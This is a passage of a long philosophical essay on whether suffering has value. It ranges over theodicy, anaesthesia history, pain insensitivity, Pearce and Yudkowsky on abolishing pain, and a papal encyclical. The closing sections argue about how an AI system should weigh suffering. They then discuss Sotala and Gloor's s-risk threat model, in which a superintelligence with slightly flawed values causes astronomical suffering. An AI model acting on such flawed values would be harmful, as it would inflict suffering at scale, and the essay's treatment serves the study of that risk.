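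Jerome Gellman suggested that no one may allow suffering unless a benefit far outweighs it. He also suggested that God may allow things a single bystander may not, because God has obligations to all people at once. In *On Gellman's Attempted Rescue*, Maitzen (2010) answers that people face conflicting obligations because their power is limited. Someone who has promised two friends a lift at the same time needs help to keep both promises, but an all-powerful being should never be in that position.

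Byerly (2018), in *Ordinary morality does not imply atheism*, argues that Maitzen and others overlook suffering that could happen but doesn't. If a passer-by stops the father, the burning never happens, so a guarantee that actual suffering benefits the sufferer needn't cover it. Perhaps God was relying on the passer-by and would never have allowed the burning. Maitzen tries to block this reply by making his principle a necessary truth, so that any suffering God allowed would have benefited the sufferer, whatever people did.

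Other believers say heaven will be so good that everyone there will accept what they suffered. Maitzen answers that forgiving a wrong doesn't justify it. Harman's argument also applies, because even if everyone later accepts their suffering, that doesn't show it was right to allow it.

Maitzen and most of his critics agree that people must keep relieving suffering, but they disagree about whether belief in God is compatible with that duty. For anyone caring for the sick, the practical danger is the milder belief that pain often does patients good.

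### The resistance to anaesthesia

In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon removed a tumour from the patient's neck. Three months later the Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson gave ether to a woman in labour, and by the end of 1847 he had switched to chloroform.

According to a popular story, the clergy then opposed Simpson because God tells Eve in Genesis that she will bring forth children in sorrow, and they gave up only when Queen Victoria took chloroform in 1853. Andrew Dickson White helped spread this story in his 1896 history of the warfare between science and theology, where he claimed that preachers had denounced Simpson "from pulpit after pulpit".

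Simpson published a pamphlet answering religious objections. He argued that the Hebrew word in Genesis meant toil rather than pain, and that God had put Adam into a deep sleep before removing his rib. But the historian A. D. Farr searched the publications of the period for a 1983 article and found very little religious opposition in them. Simpson had heard the objection from some patients and colleagues, and he seems to have expected more of it than came.

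Doctors' resistance is better documented. Charles Meigs thought labour pains were beneficial, and he also told Simpson that a woman's answers about what hurt were his best guide when he used forceps. In 1854 John Hall, the chief medical officer of the British army in the Crimea, warned his surgeons against chloroform, saying that "the smart of the knife is a powerful stimulant" and that he would rather hear a man bawl than see him sink silently into his grave. Many surgeons used chloroform anyway.

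These doctors had some reason to be cautious, because chloroform could kill. In January 1848 it killed Hannah Greener, a healthy girl of fifteen who was having a toenail removed. *The Lancet* objected to using chloroform in an ordinary labour like the Queen's because of this danger. That objection was sensible, though it became weaker as doctors learned to give anaesthetics more safely. Hall, however, claimed that the pain itself kept men alive, which was wrong.

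In *A Calculus of Suffering* (1985), the historian Martin Pernick describes how nineteenth-century American doctors gave anaesthetics more readily to educated and wealthy patients than to labourers, immigrants and Black patients, whom they thought less sensitive to pain.

### Pain relief in Mother Teresa's homes

In 1994 Robin Fox, the editor of *The Lancet*, visited the home for the dying that Mother Teresa's order ran in Calcutta. In an article that September, he praised the staff's kindness, their wound care and the home's cleanliness, but he found the medical care haphazard. Doctors visited only occasionally, and sisters and volunteers made many of the decisions. A young man with a high fever had received an antibiotic and paracetamol before a visiting doctor decided he probably had malaria. Fox was also disturbed to learn that the home stocked no strong painkillers.

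Christopher Hitchens supplied a motive in *The Missionary Position* (1995) when, as Maitzen notes, he attributed to Mother Teresa the view that intense suffering is a gift from God. He retold her own story about a patient who was dying of cancer in terrible pain. She said that Jesus must be kissing the patient, who replied, "Then please tell him to stop kissing me."

Her defenders answered both charges. David Jeffrey, Joseph O'Neill and Gilly Burn, who worked in palliative care, wrote to *The Lancet* that Indian doctors had little training in pain control and few drugs, and that strict laws kept strong painkillers even from people dying of cancer. They doubted that Fox would have found better pain relief, or as much kindness, in many Indian hospitals. Her biographer Navin Chawla said she had meant only to give some comfort and dignity to dying people whom hospitals had turned away, and had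 never meant to run hospitals.

The defence is convincing about morphine, which was very hard to get in India, as it still is in many countries. Fox's visit was too short to show why the painkillers were missing, and neither he nor Hitchens proved that Mother Teresa refused drugs she could have had. The defence is much weaker about diagnosis, because no law prevented the home from trying to find out which patients it could cure.

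Still, someone who believes that pain brings a patient closer to Christ has less reason to argue with officials about morphine. A nun may accept her own pain as part of her faith, since she chose that life. Many of the people who died in the home were Hindus or Muslims brought in from the street, and they had not agreed to suffer for a Christian purpose.

### One thousand people

Sometimes the same hardship does most people good and a few people great harm. Consider an invented example in which a hardship falls on 1,000 people. It leaves 980 of them 2 units better off and the other 20 worse off by 50 units each. The total is

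980 × 2 − 20 × 50 = 1,960 − 1,000 = +960

Someone who judges only by the total will approve of the hardship, and would still approve if the number of losers rose to 38, since 962 × 2 − 38 × 50 = +24. The main objection, from the philosopher John Rawls, is that this treats many people as if they were one. If Ruth loses 50 units this year and gains 60 the next, she has gained overall. But nobody experiences the total of 960, and each of the 20 losers is left 50 units worse off.

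Another approach gives priority to the worst off, so that a unit of well-being counts for more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. Suppose that the 20 end up worse off than everyone else, and that each unit they lose counts double:

1,960 − 2 × 1,000 = −40

The hardship is now unacceptable, though only just. It would be acceptable at a weight of 1.9 but not at 2, and it is hard to see what could settle which weight is correct. Under any fixed weight, the hardship of the 20 can also be outweighed if enough other people benefit. At double weight, 1,001 people gaining 2 units each would be enough. Absolute priority for the worst off avoids this, but then the smallest gain to one of them outweighs enormous gains to everybody else.

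A third approach requires consent. If nobody knows in advance who will lose, each person has a 2 per cent chance of losing 50 and a 98 per cent chance of gaining 2, which gives an expected gain of 0.96. Some people would reasonably accept this risk, as mountaineers and surgical patients accept theirs, and others would reasonably refuse. Under a consent rule, each person can decide for herself, provided she has an acceptable alternative.

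But babies and animals can't consent. Some policies, such as quarantine during an epidemic, also have to apply to everyone, so a strict consent rule would let one person block a measure that saves thousands. And someone who has never had a day as bad as a loss of 50 units may not understand well what she is consenting to.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give the highest priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering. In an introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding describe a rule from Ohlsson (1979), which forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if this causes someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. If a loss of 50 units means months of agony, the rule forbids the hardship, even if a million more people would each gain 2 units. If the same loss means losing a good job, the rule may allow it. Knutsson and Vinding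 also think that when people in agony say nothing could make up for it, others should respect their judgement.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects to the most extreme of these views, which counts only suffering. It implies that people should create nothing rather than a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom briefly has toothache. Hurka calls that absurd. The objection has little force against Ohlsson's rule, because a toothache is not unbearable suffering. Ohlsson's difficulty is deciding where unbearable suffering begins. It seems strange that sparing one person pain just above that line should always matter more than improving a million acceptable lives, when sparing them pain just below it need not.

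Knutsson and Vinding are most persuasive about urgency. It is urgent to help a starving man, but not to make a contented man more contented. This supports giving severe suffering much more weight than it gets when we simply add up happiness and suffering, even if it doesn't show that no amount of good could outweigh it.

The choice between these approaches matters only if people can't avoid the trade. Suppose a gentler hardship would give each of the 1,000 people a gain of 1.5 units and harm nobody. With a higher total (1,500 units) and no victims, it would be better on all four approaches.

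### Who is in a position to judge?

Most people who write about whether suffering is worthwhile live comfortably. Critics say this makes them underestimate how bad suffering is, and some evidence supports the critics. Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein (2011) asked people how painful it would be for a prisoner to sit in a freezing cell. People who had an arm in ice water while they answered thought it would be more painful, and were less willing to accept it as a method of interrogation, than people who had an arm in warm water. People who had taken their arm out of ice water a short time earlier answered much like the warm-water group.

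If so, people who have suffered are not necessarily reliable judges of suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, published an essay by a man who went backpacking in Alaska at sixteen with far too little food. He lived on about 1,300 calories a day and thinks it was probably the worst week of his life. He warns that people later recast such suffering as "a learning experience", and then notices that he has told the story of his own hunger as a joke.

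The charge of privilege gives a reason to be suspicious when comfortable people estimate how bad an experience is, especially if someone else will have it. It doesn't refute any particular argument, since a comfortable philosopher can still reason well.

The usual reply is that severe suffering can distort judgement too. The essayist agrees that agony shuts out everything else, and remarks that even the most altruistic person doesn't think of others while drowning. A man with a kidney stone might say that no good could be worth such pain, and change his mind the next morning. Knutsson and Vinding want people to respect what he says during the pain. Others would prefer to ask him the next day, when he can think about the rest of his life but can no longer feel how bad the pain was.

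The psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984) observed both judgements in the same people when he asked 18 women about anaesthesia in childbirth. A month before the birth and in early labour, they tended to want to avoid it. In active labour they tended to want it, and a month after the birth they again tended to want to avoid it.

It is hard to say which of these preferences was mistaken. The women knew best how much labour hurt while they were in it, but they could probably weigh the risks of the drug better at other times. A midwife can respect both preferences by discussing the risks beforehand and providing pain relief if a woman asks for it during labour. One woman may be glad a month later that she managed without it, but that is no reason to refuse it to another woman.

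## Which pains a good future should keep

A midwife now has to weigh pain relief against the drug's risks. If doctors could one day relieve any pain, fear or grief safely and cheaply for everyone who wanted it, people would still have to decide how much to relieve. The philosopher David Pearce would remove all suffering. Other writers would keep the suffering that people can bear, or worry that removing suffering would make people lose something else too.

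### Replacing pain with smaller pleasures

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), Pearce argues that pain and low mood evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread, which doesn't make them good for us. He wants to use genetic engineering to replace them with "gradients of bliss" in both people and animals. Everyone would always feel well, but they would feel less well when something went wrong, so they would still have a reason to fix it.

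Suppose that burning a hand on a stove now feels like −8 on some scale, and keeping the hand away feels like +2. The difference is 10. If engineers raised every experience by 10, the difference would stay the same:

(2 + 10) − (−8 + 10) = 12 − 2 = 10

Someone who always chose the better experience would keep her hand off the stove as reliably as before, even if a burn felt mildly pleasant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human values, makes a similar point about ideal decision-makers in *Serious Stories* (2009). He adds that humans don't work this way, because our brains have separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, but he guesses that Pearce is right about what engineers could eventually do.

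Urgency is a harder problem, as Paul Brand's failure to build a painless warning system suggests. A cook who feels only slightly less blissful when her sleeve catches fire might finish stirring the sauce before putting the fire out. If engineers made the dip in her mood strong enough to stop her, she would presumably want it to end, and on Brady's definition she might be suffering again. Pearce could reply that people often leave one pleasant thing for a better one without finding the first unpleasant, and that a reflex could pull her arm away before she felt anything. Nobody knows yet whether either mechanism would protect her as well as pain does.

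### A woman who feels very little pain

The best evidence that someone can live happily with very little pain or fear comes from a Scottish woman, whom Smithsonian Magazine names as Jo Cameron. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes how doctors in Inverness noticed her at 66, when she had an operation on an arthritic thumb. Patients usually find this operation very painful, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced a badly worn hip that had never hurt her. Tests also showed that her hands and feet were less sensitive than normal to painful heat.

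Cameron also had the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and that very hot chillies gave her only a pleasant glow.

She has two genetic changes that seem to affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One change is a common variant that makes the enzyme less active. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which Habib and colleagues called FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the average for four other people. Her son has the deletion but not the variant, and says he is less sensitive to pain than most people but more sensitive than his mother.

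In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues cut the same stretch of DNA out of human kidney cells. The edited cells made about half as much of the RNA that carries the instructions for FAAH as unedited cells did. The stretch normally increases the FAAH gene's activity, and losing it also seems to let the cell attach chemical tags that shut the gene down.

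This shows how the deletion could lower FAAH, but kidney cells feel no pain, so it can't show that low FAAH is why Cameron feels so little. Drug companies have spent about 20 years trying to get the same effect by blocking FAAH. One drug failed to relieve arthritic knee pain, and another caused fatal brain damage in a trial, apparently by acting on targets other than FAAH. According to Mikaeili and colleagues, no such drug has reached the clinic.

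The blog Astral Codex Ten has asked whether FAAH-OUT causes Jo Cameron's condition at all, in a passage preserved on *Jo Cameron*, a page of an index to the blog. Genetic explanations based on a few patients sometimes fail in larger groups. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* used UK Biobank, a large health database, to check 17 groups of mutations that earlier research had linked to painful disorders, and found no significant link between any of them and chronic pain. Those mutations are in different genes from Cameron's, so the result is only a reason for caution.

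Whatever the cause, Cameron lives with very little pain, and she is talkative, happy and married with two children. Her case shows that a person without much pain or fear need not be miserable or helpless. Technology Networks' *The Genetic Root of a Woman's Inability To Feel Pain* also reports that she never feels anxious or afraid, but that is based mostly on what she says about herself. The questionnaires don't show whether she grieves or feels remorse.

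Cameron also has no good replacement for pain as a warning. She has often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her flesh burning, and her joints wore out without pain to make her rest them. She has always forgotten words and mislaid her keys, which may be another drawback, since animals with too little FAAH can have poor short-term memory. She could get a new hip when she needed one, but a farm worker in Malawi with the same genes might become unable to walk.

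Survivor bias is a problem here too. Habib and colleagues think other people probably have the same condition without knowing it, but they found Cameron because she had lived to 66. If some others died young from appendicitis they never felt, their doctors would have had no reason to test their genes.

People differ a great deal in how much they suffer, even without rare mutations. *Profile*, an Astral Codex Ten article about a group that hopes to learn from Cameron's condition, mentions that redheads may need up to 20 per cent more anaesthetic, and describes a man who claims that neither he nor his father ever felt anxious. Moving everyone towards the luckier end of this range would be a much smaller step than Pearce's plan, and people could learn what it is like from those already there.

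### Keeping the pain that people can bear

Yudkowsky thinks Pearce's world is possible but isn't sure he wants it. He starts by observing that nobody enjoys a story where everything goes right. If a world without pain contains no stories worth reading, and people would only want to live in a world they'd want to read about, then a good life needs some pain.

Yudkowsky sees the weakness in this argument himself. A good story and a good life are different things, and few people find their lives empty because they haven't been in mortal danger. Readers may also want to see characters strive, which needn't be painful. He suggests that the greatest stories may be tragedies because people can feel much more intense pain than pleasure, so only pain is strong enough to move a reader. If he is right, the problem to fix is that our pleasures are too weak.

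He prefers to remove the pain that destroys people, make people harder to damage, and leave other pain in place. He imagines a world with "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". A burn would still hurt, and so would hurting a friend or losing a lover, but nobody would starve or die of AIDS.

This would change much less of human nature than Pearce's plan. Yudkowsky worries that if people delete large parts of their minds, what remains may be something much simpler that only maximises pleasure. Such a mistake could be very hard to correct, because the resulting people would feel fine.

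Caution is a good reason to go slowly, but it doesn't show that bearable pain is worth having. It is also hard to tell which pain is bearable. One person gets over a broken heart in a month, while another kills himself. A doctor who wanted to remove only unbearable pain would have to treat these two people differently, and she might not be able to tell them apart in time.

Yudkowsky admits that this option may appeal to him only because it is closer to the world he knows. A child who grew up without cancer or slavery would take their absence for granted, and might regard heartbreak as the next thing to cure. He doesn't know whether there would be any point in delaying that last step. He is more confident that the world shouldn't stay as it is, because nobody designed it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it contained exactly the right amount of pain.

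### Does happiness need contrast?

In a 1943 essay that Yudkowsky calls "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun", George Orwell suggested that people cannot describe happiness, or perhaps even imagine it, except as relief from effort or pain. Dickens could make a poor family seem happy by giving them a roast goose, but the inhabitants of fictional utopias seem to have no fun.

Orwell was writing about what people can describe and imagine. Someone arguing against removing suffering would need to make the stronger claim that people can't be happy without it. In the Gallup poll, people in poor countries were less satisfied with their lives than people in rich ones. We would expect the opposite if relief were the only source of happiness, because people with hard lives would have more to be happy about.

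A defender of the claim that suffering improves pleasure by contrast could say that poor people get too little relief to benefit. People who can't feel pain are a better test. Yudkowsky has never heard that they find their pleasures unbearably small, and Cameron, who is one of them, is cheerful. But most of these people have felt lonely or ashamed, so their lives contain other kinds of contrast.

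A more modest claim is that extreme events change how much people enjoy ordinary ones. Philip Brickman and his colleagues (1978) interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. Participants rated their pleasure in everyday activities, such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend, from 0 to 5. Lottery winners averaged 3.33 and the comparison group 3.82, so winning may have made ordinary pleasures duller. If hardship had the opposite effect, the paralysed people should have scored highest, but they averaged 3.48. The groups were small, and the researchers had no ratings from before the wins or accidents.

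Some evidence does support the idea that hardship makes good experiences better by contrast. Alyssa Croft, Elizabeth Dunn and Jordi Quoidbach (2014) surveyed almost 15,000 adults. People who had been through more adversity reported savouring good experiences more, while people still struggling with adversity reported savouring them less. Like the studies of empathy, this shows only a correlation. It also gives no reason to think that people benefit from hunger while they are hungry.

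Contrast probably improves some pleasures, but the lesser experience doesn't have to be suffering. A person with a good appetite enjoys her dinner without ever having starved, and someone in Pearce's world could compare a wonderful evening with a merely pleasant one. Yudkowsky warns that people might adjust until a speck of dust in the eye felt as bad as torture does now, though he guesses that engineers could prevent this.

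Orwell thought that socialists should aim at human brotherhood rather than at happiness, but he didn't conclude that people should stay poor. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache, who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. The toothache is still worth treating, even though the man is wrong about happiness.

### A shallower world

Noah Smith accepts that people may lose some depth as they suffer less, but he thinks the trade is worth it. His Noahpinion essay begins with *Unfinished Painting*, which Keith Haring made in 1989 while dying of AIDS. Figures fill one corner of the canvas, and the rest is bare except for streaks of dripping paint. Smith thinks Haring might never have made anything so haunting without the disease, but that the painting still wasn't worth his life. AIDS also killed about 700,000 Americans, and very few of them left a great work of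 art.

Smith's grandfather, a bombardier in the Second World War, came home uninjured and became an alcoholic. When Smith told him that a pundit had called young Americans soft for lack of adversity, his grandfather replied that he had gone through it so that they wouldn't have to. People who admire his courage should be glad that his grandchildren didn't need it. Similarly, students now need a teacher to explain how dangerous childbirth was for the women in Jane Austen's novels, but nobody would bring the danger back to help them understand the books.

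Smith has had clinical depression and thinks it made him a deeper person. He also thinks that without it he would have changed in other ways and become just as interesting, though he can't check this.

Wisdom of Crowds, an online magazine, published a reply arguing that no happy life is free of suffering. Picasso worked for decades and still left things unfinished, and anyone who grows old will have regrets and miss seeing some of the family grow up. This may well be true of everyone who has lived so far. But Smith was writing about diseases and wars, and preventing them wouldn't prevent regret. A reader made this point in a comment under the reply, saying they had never had AIDS or been in a car accident and had still suffered quite enough. The reader also doubted that Haring would simply have been happy if he had survived, since he might have had to accept being a mediocre artist.

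The reply also predicts that people in a world without friction will feel a strange void and turn to artists who suffered. If so, they will need the art more than the suffering. Someone who has never had AIDS can be moved by Haring's painting now, and her grandchildren will still be able to see it after the disease is gone. They may understand it less well than people who lost friends in the 1980s, but Smith is willing to accept that kind of loss in understanding.

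*Technocrats vs. Romantics* (2025), a blog post that also answers Smith, calls the debate pointless because people will never abolish suffering. Each solution creates a new problem, as when fossil fuels gave people plenty of energy but heated the planet. This may be right, but people face the question long before utopia, each time they learn to prevent a particular kind of suffering. For example, Smith reposted his essay in August 2025 after people attacked Orchid, a company that screens embryos for genetic diseases.

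The blog post also gives the example of toothache, which once seemed part of the human condition but turned out to be something dentists could treat. This is true where people can afford dentists, but untreated tooth decay is still one of the most common health problems worldwide.

### Purpose when nobody needs help

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", where machines do everything better than people and people can change their own bodies and minds. People would lose their jobs, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. He thinks a deeper kind would follow, because many leisure activities also depend on effort being useful. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge into their heads.

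People in that world could easily avoid boredom by altering their brains to find everything fascinating. But John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass. Even if this man were never bored, many people would think his life lacked something.

Bostrom thinks people could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals, as they do in the games Suits described. They could also have duties that no machine could take over, both to other people and to traditions. If a woman wants her father to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice is no substitute. He may have to practise hard and may be nervous, but she wants his singing, and she would be just as happy with it if he were calm.

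Some kinds of purpose would become rarer, however. A surgeon may love her work because patients would die without her, and a difficult game can't make her needed in that way. This is a real loss, and perhaps the best reason to expect that a world that had solved its problems would disappoint some people. But sparing her that loss would require other people to keep falling ill, and they have no reason to agree to that.

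### Illness and poverty in a papal encyclical

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on Catholic social teaching in the age of AI, opposes transhumanism, the project of using technology to take human beyond their natural limits. In the main passage, quoted in National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, Leo complains that people tend to see incapacity, illness, old age and suffering "primarily as a defect to be corrected", and answers that humanity often flourishes through its limitations. The Register stresses that he begins with an argument people of any culture could accept before turning to Christian faith.

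The words "primarily" and "often" make this more moderate than it may sound. A doctor can believe that an illness has brought a patient closer to her sister and still cure it. Limits also don't have to hurt. Nobody can be in two places at once or learn every trade, so people would have to make choices and rely on one another even if medicine had cured every disease. Leo's argument is much stronger for limits like these than for suffering.

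Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, speaking at the Vatican's launch of the encyclical, made a bolder claim, warning that people who escaped pain and suffering entirely might also have to extinguish love (Catholic Herald, 2026). He has a point, because anyone who loves someone risks grief, and a person who refused that risk would probably have to stop loving. But his argument applies only to suffering that comes from love, so it gives no reason to keep pains such as toothache.

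*Magnifica Humanitas* demands change on poverty. Leo says justice begins with the poorest and most vulnerable people, and he blames economic and social structures as well as individual wrongdoing for their condition. He says every person needs certain minimum conditions to flourish, including access to necessary goods, and he considers it unjust when people can't get basic technologies. Morphine is surely a necessary good for someone with advanced cancer, so a priest would be misusing the encyclical if he told a patient who had no morphine that humanity flourishes through its limitations.

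In average lives, illness and poverty are hard to separate. A child in Chad can go deaf because nobody treated an ear infection with an antibiotic, while a professor in Rome who goes deaf at eighty has probably reached a limit of the human body.

### Putting numbers on pleasure and meaning

*A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple model to argue that a painless future could be worse than the present. It scores each life by

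value = 0.4 × pleasure + 0.6 × meaning

where pleasure and meaning run from 0 to 1. A comfortable life today has 0.70 for pleasure and 0.50 for meaning, so its value is 0.58. In the painless future, pleasure rises to 0.95 but meaning falls to 0.05:

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41

Each life is worth 0.17 less, a fall of 29 per cent. The post multiplies the 0.17 by a quadrillion (10¹⁵) future lives. That number comes from a population of 10 billion over 100,000 years, which gives years of life, not the number of lives. If people live for about 100 years each, there would be 10 trillion lives, a hundredth as many.

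The size of the population doesn't affect the comparison anyway. The painless life scores lower because the model assumes that meaning falls by nine-tenths. If *M* is the meaning that remains, the painless life is better than the comfortable one whenever

0.38 + 0.6*M* > 0.58

which is true if *M* is more than one third. Meaning could fall from 0.50 to 0.34 and people would still be better off. The post admits that its arithmetic doesn't prove that meaning will collapse.

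The surveys of purpose give a rough idea of how likely such a fall is. The average score in the United States was about a fifth lower than in Indonesia, and Japan's was 36 per cent lower. A fall of 36 per cent would just cancel the gain in the model. But religion explains the differences between countries better than comfort does, and no country's score was close to nine-tenths lower.

The comparison changes again for someone who starts with less. Suppose a deprived person has as much meaning as the comfortable one but scores only 0.20 for pleasure.

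| Life | Pleasure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Painless, and meaning collapses | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Painless, and meaning falls by a third | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Deprived | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The deprived person gains from relief even if her life then loses nearly all its meaning, because 0.41 is more than 0.38. So a change that would harm a rich person could still help a poor one.

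The gain is small, though, and it depends on the weights. The post also uses a weight of 0.8 for meaning and 0.2 for pleasure. The deprived life then scores 0.44, and the painless life with almost no meaning scores only 0.23. Relief now helps the deprived person only if her score for meaning stays above about 0.31. Nobody has a good way to choose between the two sets of weights, but a person who is offered food or medicine can decide for herself how much pleasure and meaning matter to her.

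### Deciding about each kind of pain

Pearce and Yudkowsky propose general rules, but the answers to the four questions can differ from one pain to another. The table assumes that relief is safe and available to everyone.

| Pain | Best reason to keep it | What a good future could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agony in the last weeks of an illness | None, once doctors know the cause | Remove it if the patient wants |
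| Hunger from lack of food | It makes people look for food | Provide the food and leave ordinary appetite alone |
| A burn or a broken bone | It protects the body | Keep it until something milder protects people as well |
| A runner's aching legs | She may want the race to be hard | Let her decide |
| Remorse | It fits what the person did, and may stop her doing it again | Keep it, but treat guilt that is out of all proportion |
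| Grief | It may be part of loving someone | Leave it to the mourner, and offer help if she can't cope |

Grief is the hardest case. In Pearce's world, a mother whose son died would be less happy than before, and might give up everything else to honour his memory, but she would not be in agony. Brady would say this response is too weak for her loss. They disagree about how people should respond to a death, and no experiment could show which of them is right. A widow who has the means to end her grief can follow either view. She may want to mourn for a year and then sleep through the night again.

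Remorse is different because other people have an interest in it. A man who has beaten his wife might gladly take a pill that removed his guilt, and she might then be in more danger. If people could switch off remorse at will, those who most needed it would probably be among the first to do so.

People also can't choose for themselves before they are born. Screening embryos for a disease that would kill a child at five is fairly easy to defend, since the disease would do the child no good. Giving a child Cameron's deletion would be much riskier. The child might be cheerful all her life, or she might bleed to death at six from an injury she hadn't noticed, and she couldn't choose to have ordinary pain later. A treatment that adults could start and stop would be safer to try first. But parents who wait for one are also making a choice for their child, who will live with ordinary pain in the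 meantime.

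## How an aligned AI should treat suffering

Parents deciding whether to give a child Cameron's deletion would probably ask an AI system for advice, as many people already do about medical problems. The answer would depend partly on how the system weighed the child's pain against whatever she might learn from it. A mistake by the system could harm many more children than one parent's mistake, because the system would give the same bad advice to everyone who asked.

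An aligned AI is one that reliably acts on the values and interests it should serve. It should not value suffering for its own sake, even if the many people who value suffering for the growth it brings are right about that growth.

### Counting the same good twice

Suppose that suffering has only instrumental value. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suffering is worth having only when it leads to some other good, such as growth, skill or meaning.
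2. A system that values growth, skill and meaning correctly already gives full credit for them, however people come by them.
3. If the system gives credit for suffering as well, it counts one good twice when growth follows, and counts a good that isn't there when no growth follows.
4. So the extra credit can't improve the system's decisions, and it will make some of them worse.

In an invented example, a harsh course and a gentle course each give a student 10 units of growth. The harsh one causes her 6 units of suffering and the gentle one causes her 1. Another person is starving, with 8 units of suffering and no growth.

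| Case | Growth | Suffering | Growth − suffering | Growth + suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh course | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Gentle course | 10 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Starvation | 0 | 8 | −8 | 8 |

A system that subtracts suffering recommends the gentle course, while one that adds it recommends the harsh course, even though the student suffers 5 more units and learns nothing extra. The second system also scores the starving person at 8, so giving her enough food to end her suffering would lower the total to 0.

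Even a tiny credit has this effect. Let *w* be the weight that the system gives to suffering:

score = growth + *w* × suffering

With *w* = 0.01, the harsh course scores 10.06 and the gentle one 10.01. With *w* = 0, both score 10, and the system has no reason to prefer either. Developers therefore have to give suffering a negative weight rather than leave it out.

A system that counted suffering as a benefit would also keep doing so after suffering stopped being useful. If a teacher invented a gentler course that taught just as well, the system would advise students not to switch to it.

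Someone could defend the credit as a rule of thumb, because growth is hard to measure and suffering might be a sign that it is coming. But the studies of growth that had comparison groups give this idea little support. Signs also become less reliable when someone aims at them directly (Goodhart's law). A school that cares only about exam results may teach pupils little except how to pass exams. Aiming at suffering could likewise produce suffering without growth, since it is much easier to make people suffer than to make them wise.

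Someone who thinks suffering can be part of a good, as Brady thinks grief is, will reject the first step. They still don't need the credit for suffering, because a system could instead value a fitting response to a death. That would count in favour of a widower's grief but not his toothache, whereas a credit for suffering would count in favour of both.

One real disagreement remains, over whether suffering that belongs to a good whole counts against it. Suppose that a harsh course gives the student 12 units of growth and 6 of suffering, and a gentle one gives her 8 and 1. Parfit would subtract the suffering, which leaves 6 for the harsh course and 7 for the gentle one, so the gentle course comes out slightly ahead. On the contributor model that Janaway takes from Hassan, the suffering may not count against the whole, and then the harsh course is better, by 12 to 8. An AI system can help without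 settling this dispute, by describing both courses to the student and letting her choose.

### A mistake that would be hard to undo

Some researchers worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

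Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that the energy of a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of those minds suffered badly, there would be 10¹⁹ sufferers, more than a billion times the number of people alive today.

One way this could happen is what Sotala and Gloor call flawed realization, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but has a flaw that changes the result drastically. Their historical example comes from Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because a half-conscious woman might have sexual dreams, and thought avoiding this mattered more than relieving her pain. An AI that learned its values from those people might have agreed. Sotala and Gloor also mention that a flawed process could pick up people's tendency to glorify suffering.

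They suggest that even a small error of this kind could cause more suffering than an AI whose goals had nothing to do with ours. Such an AI might kill people, but it wouldn't keep them in pain because it thought pain was good for them.

Pain could also be useful to the AI itself. It guides behaviour in animals, and may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that built robots or programs to work for it might make them able to feel pain if that made them work better. Nobody knows whether programs can suffer, but if they can, a system that valued suffering for the skill it produces would have one more reason to build such workers.

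All this is speculation about machines that don't exist, and people who take the risk seriously disagree about how important it is. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* accepts that reducing these risks matters less to someone who expects the far future to be very good overall. It also recommends focusing on preventing the worst outcomes rather than on removing all suffering from typical ones. Yudkowsky similarly wants to protect people from the pain that destroys them before worrying about heartbreak.

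The argument from permanence also applies on Earth. In 1847, a woman whose obstetrician shared Charles Meigs's opinion of labour pains could look for another obstetrician. Doctors could also change their minds after watching colleagues use chloroform. Progress would have been slower if every doctor had consulted the same adviser and that adviser had agreed with Meigs.

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by jonleighton and david-veldran, argues that this could happen to a whole society. It warns that an AI could serve people's present values faithfully and still cause great suffering, because those values include flaws that people don't notice. Its examples include larger factory farms and a future that copies lives full of chronic pain. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* makes a similar argument from history.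 It argues that past societies committed atrocities without recognising them, so it would be suspicious if people had stopped doing so thirty years ago. It adds that such mistakes do more damage as people become more powerful.

These writers want governments and developers to put preventing suffering first, which demands much more than refusing to treat suffering as valuable. Permanence is also a reason to be careful about removing suffering, as Yudkowsky was about deleting parts of the human mind. An AI could prevent too little suffering or remove too much, so people need to be able to correct it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, makes this a priority for now because faulty training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views.

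### Whose opinions a system learns

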